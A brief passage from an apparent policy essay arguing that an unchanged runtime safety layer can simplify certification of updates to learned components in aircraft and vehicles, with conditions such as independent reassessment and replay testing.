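A safety layer could make that judgement easier because it can stay the same when the learned component changes. This is an aim of the ASTM standard for aircraft. EASA applies similar logic to AI tools used on the ground, which may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

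That seems the right basis for a rule, with some conditions. Any change to the layer, its sensors, the envelope or the operational design domain should require a new independent assessment. A change to the learned component alone could get faster approval if every command still passes through the unchanged layer. The developer would also have to replay recorded trips, then release the update to a few vehicles, to show that the layer doesn't intervene more often than assumed in the safety case.
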